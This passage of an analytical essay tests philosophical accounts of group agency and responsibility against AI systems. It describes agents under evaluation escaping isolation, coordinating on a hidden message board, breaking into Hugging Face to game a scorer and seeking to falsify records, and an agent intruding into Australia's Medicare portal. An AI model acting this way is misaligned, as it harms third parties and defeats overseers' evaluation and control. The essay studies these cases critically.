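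*Digital democracies lecture series hosts David Runciman* (2024), a notice from the Technical University of Munich, reports Runciman's view that societies must take the checks and balances they have applied to governments and corporations and adapt them to AI. But those checks work mostly through the people inside these institutions. Voters dismiss ministers, shareholders replace directors, and courts imprison officials. Whether the checks would work on an AI system depends on how closely it resembles a corporation in the relevant ways.

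### The corporation as a kind of AI

Christian List (2021) examines the resemblance in more detail in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the definition of an agent that he and Pettit had applied to groups, and suggests that a group agent is itself an AI system that runs on people instead of circuits. The logician Rohit Parikh had coined "social software" for voting rules and other procedures that people carry out much as a computer carries out a program. In the security cabinet, the software is the agreed way of combining votes, and the ministers run it.

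If List is right, nobody who accepts corporate agents can reject machine agents just because they are artificial. This does not show that any particular machine is an agent, which List treats as a question of evidence. He links Dennett's intentional stance to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine does well if a human judge cannot tell its written answers from a person's. A system that we can usefully interpret as an agent will probably do well in a suitable version of this test, and a system that does well can probably be usefully interpreted as an agent. Unlike Dennett, List counts such success only as a sign that the system really has beliefs and goals.

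The sign has become harder to interpret since he wrote. A language model learns from human-written text, so it would probably sound as if it had beliefs and goals even if it had none. How AI agents behave when they meet an obstacle is better evidence of beliefs and goals than how they describe themselves.

### When nobody is fully to blame

List's practical concern is the responsibility gap, which he defines with help from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap arises when an entity with only minimal agency causes harm, nobody else is fully responsible for that harm, and a human who did the same thing would be. His example for groups is the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. For machines, he cites Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that nobody can in principle predict what a learning machine will do, so its makers and operators cannot fairly be held responsible for what it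 does.

List rightly doubts that an AI system's unpredictability is enough to excuse the people who develop, own or operate it. A tiger's keeper cannot predict when it will escape either, which is a good reason to hold him liable if it does. But List thinks a responsibility gap could still open if the developers, owners, operators and regulators had all taken proper care and the system did harm anyway.

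On his account, people answer for the conduct of a group or a machine only through the parts they played in it. They may have knowingly carried it out, as an official or operator does, authorised it, as a director or regulator does, or designed the organisation or system. OpenAI played all of these parts in the Medicare case and admitted falling short, so there is little sign of a gap in responsibility there. A gap is more likely in a chain like the Singapore bank's, if the bank, the software firm and the developer can all show that they were careful.

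List does not conclude from a responsibility gap that the machine itself is responsible, just as we don't blame a hurricane for flattening a town. A machine would first have to meet the same conditions of judgement, information and control as a group. It would also need what Pettit calls conversability, the capacity to respond to reasons. We can tell a company's ethics committee that a policy is unfair and expect an answer that addresses the complaint, whereas with a dog that steals food we can only move the food out of reach.

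List therefore proposes that regulators permit an autonomous AI system to make high-stakes decisions, for example in medicine, finance or war, only if engineers have made it fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives have taken on full responsibility for what it does. Assets or insurance may have to back the arrangement. The rule would stop a company from avoiding liability by blaming the algorithm.

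Engineers could try to build a moral agent by programming constraints or by training a system on examples of good decisions. Constraints are easier to check in advance, but nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might have to choose between hitting a child and scraping a parked vehicle. A trained system can handle unforeseen situations better, but it is harder to be sure beforehand how it will behave. Where neither approach is realistic, List suggests holding owners or operators strictly liable, as food companies sometimes are.

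### Da Silva's objections

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, rejects both of List's conditions. He thinks that requiring machines to have moral understanding would lead to deaths. Doctors often injure or misdiagnose patients, so a program that makes fewer mistakes is worth having even if it does not understand what a wrong is. Regulators can test it, monitor it, and take it off the market. Da Silva also wrote that AI able to reason at all was still largely conceptual. Later systems have overtaken that claim, but his argument does not depend on it, because being able to discuss its duties would not make a hospital scanner better at finding tumours.

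He objects that liability transfer is unfair. The gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, so making one person fully liable means they answer for more than their share. Existing strict liability covers smaller harms, such as food poisoning, and he knows of no case where it covers anything on the scale of a mistaken military strike. The people who answer for a company also agreed to do so when they took up their posts, and nobody has yet agreed to answer for AI.

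Da Silva anticipates the reply that a firm could accept liability in return for permission to use the system. He responds that the most plausible version is a company being liable for its products, which the law already provides for. The justification then does not depend on the machine's own agency. This is his strongest point against List, because it suggests that the corporate precedent may apply to the firm behind the system without supporting any conclusion about the system itself.

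For medical AI, Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable. This differs less from List's proposal than it seems to, since somebody has to pay the premiums. If manufacturers pay them, the result is close to strict liability with compulsory insurance. If taxpayers do, the firms that profit from the system pay no more towards its accidents than anyone else. Da Silva's fairness objection is therefore strong against blaming people who were careful, but much weaker against charging them.

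### Erskine's test of reflexive autonomy

Erskine has a different reason for doubting that present machines can bear responsibility. In 2024 she compared institutional moral agents with flesh-and-blood ones (human beings) and synthetic ones, which she considered hypothetical. All three must be able to deliberate, reflect on their conduct and act accordingly, though a machine need not do so more perfectly than people do.

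Anyone who argues that a group is an agent has to show that it is a single agent and not just a number of people. A machine is usually easy to identify as a single unit, so the difficulty is showing that its decisions are its own. Erskine's example of a machine whose decisions are not its own is the Phalanx, a naval weapon that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without human intervention. It only reacts in the way its designers specified, although people call it autonomous.

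Erskine requires reflexive autonomy, meaning that a machine could evaluate and revise the code that guides it, for its own reasons, and could genuinely choose to act otherwise. Until a machine has it, the machine's plans and preferences belong to the people who built and operate it. This autonomy is internal, so a soldier forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian still has it, because she has lost her freedom but can still reflect on what she is doing. Erskine judged that no machine had reflexive autonomy in 2024, and took no position on whether one ever could.

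Her test applies awkwardly to language models, because their dispositions come from training rather than written code, and a model does not normally change its own parameters while carrying out a task. Human beings cannot rewrite their neurons either. States come closest to meeting the test literally, since they can amend their constitutions. A fairer test would be whether a system can find fault with the aims its training gave it and behave differently as a result.

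AI agents already revise their plans, as the one at the Medicare portal did, but changing a method is not the same as rejecting an aim. Even if an agent abandoned a task on moral grounds, we would have to ask whether its developer had trained it to do so. Such training alone could not disqualify the refusal as the agent's own. A woman brought up as a Quaker may refuse to fight because of her upbringing, and we still regard the refusal as hers, partly because she could have rejected what her parents taught her, as many children of Quakers have.

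A model's stated reasons are uncertain evidence of why it acted. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. People also misreport why they act, but a company usually leaves minutes, emails and witnesses that an investigator can use to check its official explanation.

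*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024, revised March 2025) sets a lower standard. For List, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative courses of action to choose from, and controls what it does through its beliefs and goals. He thinks we should credit a system with these capacities if they are part of the best explanation of its behaviour. In 2021 he wrote that AI comparable to human intelligence was not yet a reality, but he now thinks it is increasingly becoming one.

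To illustrate the condition about control, suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. If she had not intended to vote yes, she would have kept it down, and if she had intended to in slightly different circumstances, she would still have raised it. Her intention therefore explains the movement better than the exact state of her neurons, which could have varied without changing her vote. List applies the same reasoning to AI systems, arguing that a system's goals control what it does if its behaviour changes systematically with them and a detailed description of its algorithm explains that behaviour less well.

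He does not think a deterministic algorithm rules this out. A complete description of a computer's circuits may allow only one next step, while a description of the same system as an agent omits most of that detail and allows several. He excludes chess computers and thermostats because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. He also answers the objection that most AI systems act only when someone prompts them. In his view, such a system is like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time.

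An AI agent could meet all of List's conditions and still fail Erskine's test, because only Erskine requires an agent to be able to revise its goals. They are closer on responsibility, since List holds that moral responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought as well as free will. List's later work makes it easier to say that an AI system chooses, but it gives no reason to reject Erskine's conclusion about moral agency.

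### Where a company and a machine differ

The oldest objection to corporate agents is that their actions reduce to those of their members. A reductionist can redescribe a cabinet's decision, for example, as something that three ministers did under a rule. This objection does not apply to an AI system, which has no human members. List argues that developers cause an AI system's behaviour much as parents help to cause their adult child's, but do not make up the system as members make up a group. So an AI system's aims, if it has any, are harder to reduce to those of particular people than a state's are.

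The same difference means that the best argument for group minds does not apply to AI systems. The discursive dilemma shows that a group's view can differ from its members' views, and List acknowledges that he has no equivalent theorem for AI. He replies that he does not need one, because nobody supposed that an AI system's attitudes were made up of human attitudes. This is fair, but he still has to show that the system has attitudes at all, whereas a state that signs a treaty has at least some officials who understand the text.

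Members can also object to what their institution is doing. During the My Lai massacre in March 1968, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. An AI system has no members who could do this. Developers can train a model so that its copies tend to refuse certain orders, but if the developers overlook a kind of wrongdoing, every copy may commit it.

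Erskine also argues that a machine without emotions would not hate an enemy, which might prevent some atrocities. But it would also lack sympathy, would not care what others thought of it, and would have no reason to spare prisoners in the hope that its own side would be spared. Soldiers have often held back for reasons like these. Some philosophers argue that a group can deserve blame only because it acquires something like feeling from its members. If they are right, a company's fitness for blame depends on something that a machine lacks. List answers that different mechanisms could make a system responsive to reasons, and that a machine's need not involve members. He does not claim that any existing system is responsive to reasons in this way.

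An AI agent has no money to pay a fine. Legislators could change this by letting AI agents own property, as they did for companies. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make the robots responsible for repairing damage they caused. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List answers that directors and managers remain responsible for their own part in what a company does, even though the company is a legal person. But people form companies partly to limit what the owners can lose, and a developer could give an electronic person a small fund and leave victims to claim only against that.

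Da Silva expects that if an AI system lacked legal personhood, its developer would hold the money, so any payment would be ordinary corporate responsibility. Even if a machine had its own account, a fine might not change its behaviour, because fines work on companies only when directors and shareholders want to keep the money. The lack of assets is therefore a minor obstacle to compensating victims but a serious one to deterring machines. List's limit on corporate rights would apply here too, so an AI system should own property only if this served beings that matter for their own sake.

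A machine is an easier target for punishment than a state. Iraqis who had nothing to do with the invasion of Kuwait suffered for it, but Erskine points out that a synthetic agent would have no members for a penalty to hurt. Punishing it might still harm other people, such as an old man who depends on a care robot, and some might pity the machine. In one military test, a robot built like a stick insect cleared mines by stepping on them and lost its legs one after another. When it was dragging itself forward on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane.

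A penalty that nobody suffers may achieve very little. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we cannot punish an autonomous weapon and so cannot hold it responsible. Using one would therefore be unfair either to its victims, who would have nobody to blame, or to an officer, who would be blamed for something he could not control. Switching off a dangerous system is worthwhile, but it is a safety measure, like recalling a faulty car, rather than a punishment.

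The greatest difficulty for the precedent is how easily a developer can alter an AI system. The American occupiers remade the Japanese state after 1945, but they needed years and relied on Japanese officials, legislators and voters. A developer can retrain a model or change its standing instructions without any such cooperation. In 2019 Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä used the analogy between robots and groups to reach a more sceptical conclusion than List's, arguing that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would lack autonomy because of how it acquired its aims. List's comparison with parents is weak here because parents cannot reset an adult child.

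Altering an AI system also threatens its identity over time. Denmark could hold Norway in 1933 to a promise made in 1919, but it is unclear what would bind a model after its next update. The power to alter a system helps victims, however, because the developer can correct a fault instead of only penalising it. That power also gives the developer much of the control that makes someone responsible.

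A developer's control over an AI system depends on who runs it. Da Silva discusses diagnostic tools that keep learning after a hospital buys them, so the programmers cannot foresee every change and lose the contact they would need to supervise the tools. Nobody then controls such a tool the way a board controls its company. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download also cannot recall the copies, though it could have chosen not to release the model.

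### Groups that mix people and machines

Companies and ministries also use AI agents internally, which raises the question of whether a machine can be a member of a group agent. Philosophers discussed this question and the analogy between corporate agents and AI systems at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop that the Institute for Ethics in AI held in Oxford in July 2025. The speakers included Erskine, Mäkelä and Kendy Hess, an American philosopher who has argued that companies act freely and are not controlled by outside forces.

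David Storrs-Fox, the workshop's host, begins *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated products to thousands of patients although the risk was known. Many doctors, managers and politicians contributed, but each person's share may have been small. He thinks the health service and the British state were themselves culpable, and that they could be because they were made up of people who could understand moral matters.

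Storrs-Fox then imagines the aircraft maker Boeing with AI systems working as engineers, managers and quality inspectors. As long as some of its members were human, the company would still understand moral matters. But he argues that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply that understanding to the act. A mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate role in producing its actions, so a company with a human board but no people involved in its safety decisions might not be culpable for a crash.

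Suppose the ministers in the security cabinet let an AI system decide from satellite images whether the neighbour broke the treaty, but still vote on whether a breach would justify a strike. Two of the three think it would, so the cabinet attacks if the system reports a breach and not otherwise. Because the ministers' opinions could be the same in both cases, the cabinet's decision no longer depends only on its human members' views and its procedure. List and Pettit's claim about supervenience would then fail unless they counted the machine as a member. On Storrs-Fox's test, the cabinet would be culpable for a mistaken strike if a minister could have questioned the report in time, but might not be if the report launched the aircraft automatically.

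Storrs-Fox argues that the human members of a mixed group of people and machines may not form a group agent that we could blame instead. The left-handed employees of a company are not an agent, because nothing coordinates them separately from the rest of the company, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with machines would not make them one. The mixed group may therefore be the only group to blame.

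He also thinks mixed groups could help close responsibility gaps. If an AI agent acts as a member of a properly structured group, its act is the group's, and the group can answer for it. He concludes that we will often have reason to require AI agents to act only within such groups, as far as possible. On this view, the corporate precedent would be useful even if no machine is a moral agent.

Under Storrs-Fox's test, a company seems to benefit from removing people from its decisions, since having fewer people in the relevant places reduces what it can be culpable for. He can reply that the directors who removed them were human and could have foreseen the danger, so the company would be culpable for that decision even if not for each later act. This is a good reply where the danger was foreseeable, and it explains why he wants regulators to look at how a group is organised before anything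 goes wrong.

It is harder to make sure that the people in the right places actually make decisions. Erskine describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic gun turret that can identify and track targets by itself. Its makers require an operator to enter a password and give a further command before it fires. People tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Erskine fears that operators will come to see themselves as obeying the weapon. A soldier who approves every target the turret proposes satisfies the rule that a human must decide, although he may not be judging any of the targets himself.

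## Whether an AI system acting abroad has goals of its own

A soldier who approves every target an automated turret proposes might say afterwards that the turret wanted to fire. Each position in the debate over whether states are persons has its own test for whether he is right.

As-if theorists ask whether attributing a goal helps us predict what the machine will do. Realists also want the goal to explain something that facts about the machine's maker and user do not. Group-agency theorists look for attitudes that stay coherent across settings. Practice theorists look at who treats the machine as having aims and what follows when they do. We can apply all these tests without settling whether the machine is conscious.

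The turret passes the first test, since we can predict its movements by supposing it wants to hit whatever it is tracking. It fails the second, because its designers' specification explains everything it does. Language models are harder to classify, because nobody writes down in advance everything they will prefer.

### Preferences and their wording

A rational actor in Wendt's sense has transitive desires, so if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models' choices have this structure. The study asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The events came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The study presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model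 chose each event.

A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three events, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The largest models had them in less than 1 per cent of sets.

Mazeika and colleagues then estimated each event's utility, a number for how much the model values it. They assumed that the utility of an event x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that the probability of a model choosing x over y is

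P(x over y) = N( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better event about 84 per cent of the time. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. An as-if theorist needs little more than this.

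Realists will be more interested in the values the choices implied. Those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. It is hard to imagine anyone at OpenAI choosing that ratio, or any user requesting it. Larger models also tended to have similar utilities, even when different companies made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text.

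The method may have created some of this structure, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot express indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express are highly unstable across ways of presenting the question, and that attempts to steer them by prompting have erratic effects. They concluded that small changes in method can greatly change such a study's results. This instability matters a lot on List and Pettit's account, since a cabinet could hardly be said to have a policy if its answer changed whenever a journalist rephrased the question.

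People's choices also depend on wording. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the results as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the programme whose outcome was certain, but when they described the same results as deaths, only 22 per cent did. So sensitivity to wording doesn't show that a model has no preferences, and averaging over wordings, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can reveal a steady tendency. But an AI agent working abroad receives its task in one wording, so the average may be a poor guide to what it does there.

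Answering hypothetical questions is also very different from pursuing a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that had to cross a grid to reach a target square. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones and decoded from its internal states a rough map of the grid, including its own position and the target's. The agent's moves broadly fitted that map. Wendt had to infer a state's inner organisation from its conduct, whereas researchers can partly check a model's directly. They still say that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems, and in this experiment they had chosen the goal themselves.

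*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a task from cognitive science in which participants choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model differed little. So if a model has characteristic aims, they probably belong to the model more than to any one copy of it.

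### Models that play states

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled all eight countries and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from diplomacy to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic.

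The eight countries had different aims because the researchers' instructions assigned them, so a country's aims mostly reflect those instructions. A tendency to escalate in every role is more likely to come from the model itself.

Even such a tendency may not hold from one setting to another. In 2026 Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, published a study of 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model chose to give way or withdraw. But GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. Max Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models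 broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their responses. A foreign ministry that tested a model only in open-ended games could therefore badly misjudge the advice it would give a minister facing a deadline.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of these studies set up artificial choices. The fullest evidence of what AI agents sought in a real intrusion comes from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company with offices in New York and Paris that hosts AI models and datasets. It happened about three weeks after an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal.

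According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, the company was testing its models on an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Many of the 898 tasks were impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model.

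From 8 July, OpenAI's agents found ways to leave one another notes in a shared software system and to reach the internet. By 13 July they had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI reported that the agents together behaved much as coordinated human attackers do. A defence ministry that found the same traces in its own network might well have inferred that a hostile state was responsible.

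METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the more detailed account of motive. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be unable to contact one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

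Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. According to METR, they didn't because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine their records and fail anyone who had not used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for a way past this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not switched on. They went into Hugging Face's systems mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

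The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer is the best evidence for a realist in this case. Neither the company that made the agents nor the staff who ran the test held that belief, and the agents' behaviour makes very little sense without it. An observer could have predicted the German invasion of 1941 from Hitler's plans, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned the break-in.

Prediction is a harder test. Someone who assumed on 8 July that the agents wanted to show their skill with the specified flaws would have expected the stuck ones to fail. Assuming that they wanted a passing score would have been more useful, because stuck agents with that goal would look for another way to get one. Neither assumption would have been enough to predict that Hugging Face would be a target, and METR worked out the agents' beliefs only afterwards.

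### How good is the inference?

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out. Most were too long for people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. For 100 agents that joined the attack when it was growing fastest, on the morning of 11 July, the analysis listed every reason for joining in their transcripts.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
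|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to the analysis, the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these classifications closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion, did the analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had been deceptive.

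A model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of why it acts, as Turpin's experiment with option A showed, though there is some reason to trust it more here. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer would not see it.

Their conduct also fits METR's account. The agents would have had little use for stolen flags, since they could already calculate them. One of the busiest coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its practice program and assigned other agents to find the link. When they found none, it seems to have lost interest in the attack, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

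OpenAI's report says instead that the agents were looking to cheat by finding solutions online. The table partly supports this account too, and METR admits that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of someone else's attempt could show both how to solve a task and how the scorer judged it. METR's account explains more because it covers what the agents did after they had the flags. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score, so the disagreement is about how they tried to get it.

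If investigators had told fresh copies of the research model that nobody would check their records, and the copies had simply submitted their flags, there would have been much stronger evidence that the false belief explained the behavior. METR could not run this test because OpenAI had closed off access to the model after the incident.

OpenAI ran a different comparison that bears on whether the goal was stable. When it repeated the evaluation with the software and standing instructions it uses in its products, the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This may show that the goal was shallow, since a page of instructions could remove most of its effect. Or the agents may still have wanted to pass but now respected a limit on how, as soldiers with the same mission behave differently under stricter rules of engagement. To tell which, we would need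 to know whether agents under the stricter instructions still looked for other shortcuts.

### What people said the agents wanted

Practice theorists have plenty of material, because everyone involved described the agents as having aims. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Fortune also wrote that the AI had not known it was hacking.

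The transcripts that METR described a month later contradict the second claim. In many of them the agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, and one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the practice server. A few agents asked whether the attack was ethical, and at least one refused to take part. If an agent had an aim simply because people treated it as having one, Fortune could not have been wrong about what the agents were doing. It was wrong, which suggests that reporters and investigators were trying to describe something that did not depend on their descriptions.

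The agents also treated one another as actors. They took names, accepted assignments and apologised for false alarms. After one of them accidentally posted in another's name and set off an action nobody wanted, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had authorised what. Jackson's point that practice determines whose act a signature performs applies well here, but the signatures had no binding force outside the board.

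### Whose goal it was

The individual agent is the most obvious candidate for having goals of its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which implies that the agents were pursuing something other than what the company had asked for. Their goal was still close to the assignment. If parents send a child to French lessons and she sets out to get top marks without learning French, that aim is hers, even though her parents put her in the class. The agents' aim of passing without using the specified flaw was theirs in the same sense. This does not show that they met Erskine's test of reflexive autonomy, because an agent that hesitated over the ethics of the attack usually carried on. In one transcript, the reasons given for carrying on were that the task was impossible and that the other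 agents were doing it.

Some agents also worked against their own scores. Learning about the scorer often meant running an experiment that could ruin the agent's own task, and agents near the end of their budgets volunteered to run these experiments. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to sacrifice its run. Another decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit and removed a device it had set up to send the others information about the scorer. Neither the company nor the users had asked for such sacrifices.

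Because of these sacrifices, one might attribute the goal to the whole collection of agents, and OpenAI's report does describe an "automated agent collective" with objectives. The collection had some of the features that group-agency theorists look for. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, it asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate an outsider, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the procedures were inconsistent. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

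The agents did not decide on the attack itself through any procedure. Once one agent had shown that a way in existed, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined within hours. Wendt requires a central authority with the power to bind members before a group can have corporate intentions, and the agents had none. Even the busiest early coordinator issued only about a tenth of the assignments while it was active, and it was not a main organiser of the attack. Bratman's account, in which people each intend to do their part together, fits the attack better than List and Pettit's. Because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, they may also have agreed without deciding anything. METR noticed that they immediately understood messages that looked too brief to make sense on their own.

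OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and an agent that cheats spoils the measurement. As-if theorists, who explain a state's goals as those of its ministers, therefore cannot explain the agents' cheating as the goal of anyone on OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI's training did produce much of the agents' disposition to cheat. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Whether the company is to blame for a disposition it produced without wanting it is a separate question.

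The evaluation's design is the least likely of the candidates to have a goal, but it explains much of the agents' behaviour. An agent that would not give up on an unsolvable task had no honest way to pass. Such tasks made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Even so, most agents with an unsolvable task probably never used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were only 20,000 and the tasks were spread evenly, about 4,400 agents would have had an unsolvable one, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to use the board.

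In 2011, Georgia state investigators reported cheating at 44 Atlanta schools, where staff under pressure to meet test targets had corrected pupils' answers. The targets explain why the cheating spread, but they led to it only because teachers and principals wanted to keep their jobs and earn their bonuses. Similarly, ExploitGym's impossible tasks could lead to a break-in only because the agents already pursued a passing score, which their training had rewarded them for doing.

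## Who answers when an AI system does wrong abroad

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was also taking a test, though a much easier one than ExploitGym. If it had a goal of its own, it was probably to find the figures on medical spending. Somebody had to answer to Australia for the break-in, whether or not the agent had such a goal.

### The Medicare case, June to November 2026

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California). The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then tried the Medicare portal and found that it could run commands on the server through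 the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept a way back in.

Marles told ABC radio in September that the agent had dealt with the Institute and two other government websites as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026), but his description leaves out the failed attempt.

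OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff found the email in a routine check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. On 18 September officials advised the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, that the breach had no regulatory implications. The agency's security chief said the same day that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Albanese announced it five days later.

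OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September, and The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company would set up an Australian task force to prevent future attacks. The following week its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before parliament's committee on AI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated" and the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, and he agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations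 worldwide about similar incidents.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. It released the recommendations that day, but not the review itself. Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Companies would have to report incidents quickly; until then, reporting had been voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

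As of late November, there were no reports of charges against OpenAI. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, but the Associated Press story in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* calls this unclear. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

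### Who did it and who was at fault

Australian ministers mostly described the break-in as the agent's act, but their complaints were about OpenAI. Marles said that the agent "effectively hacked into that medical portal and got that information anyway". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the government's November media release, which refers to "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Albanese objects to the company's delay and its use of a public mailbox.

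OpenAI also described its software as the actor, writing in its email to Services Australia that an "OpenAI model identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". Companies seldom write about their programs this way. When a bank's software charges a customer twice, the bank says it made the charge twice, not that its program took an action the bank did not intend.

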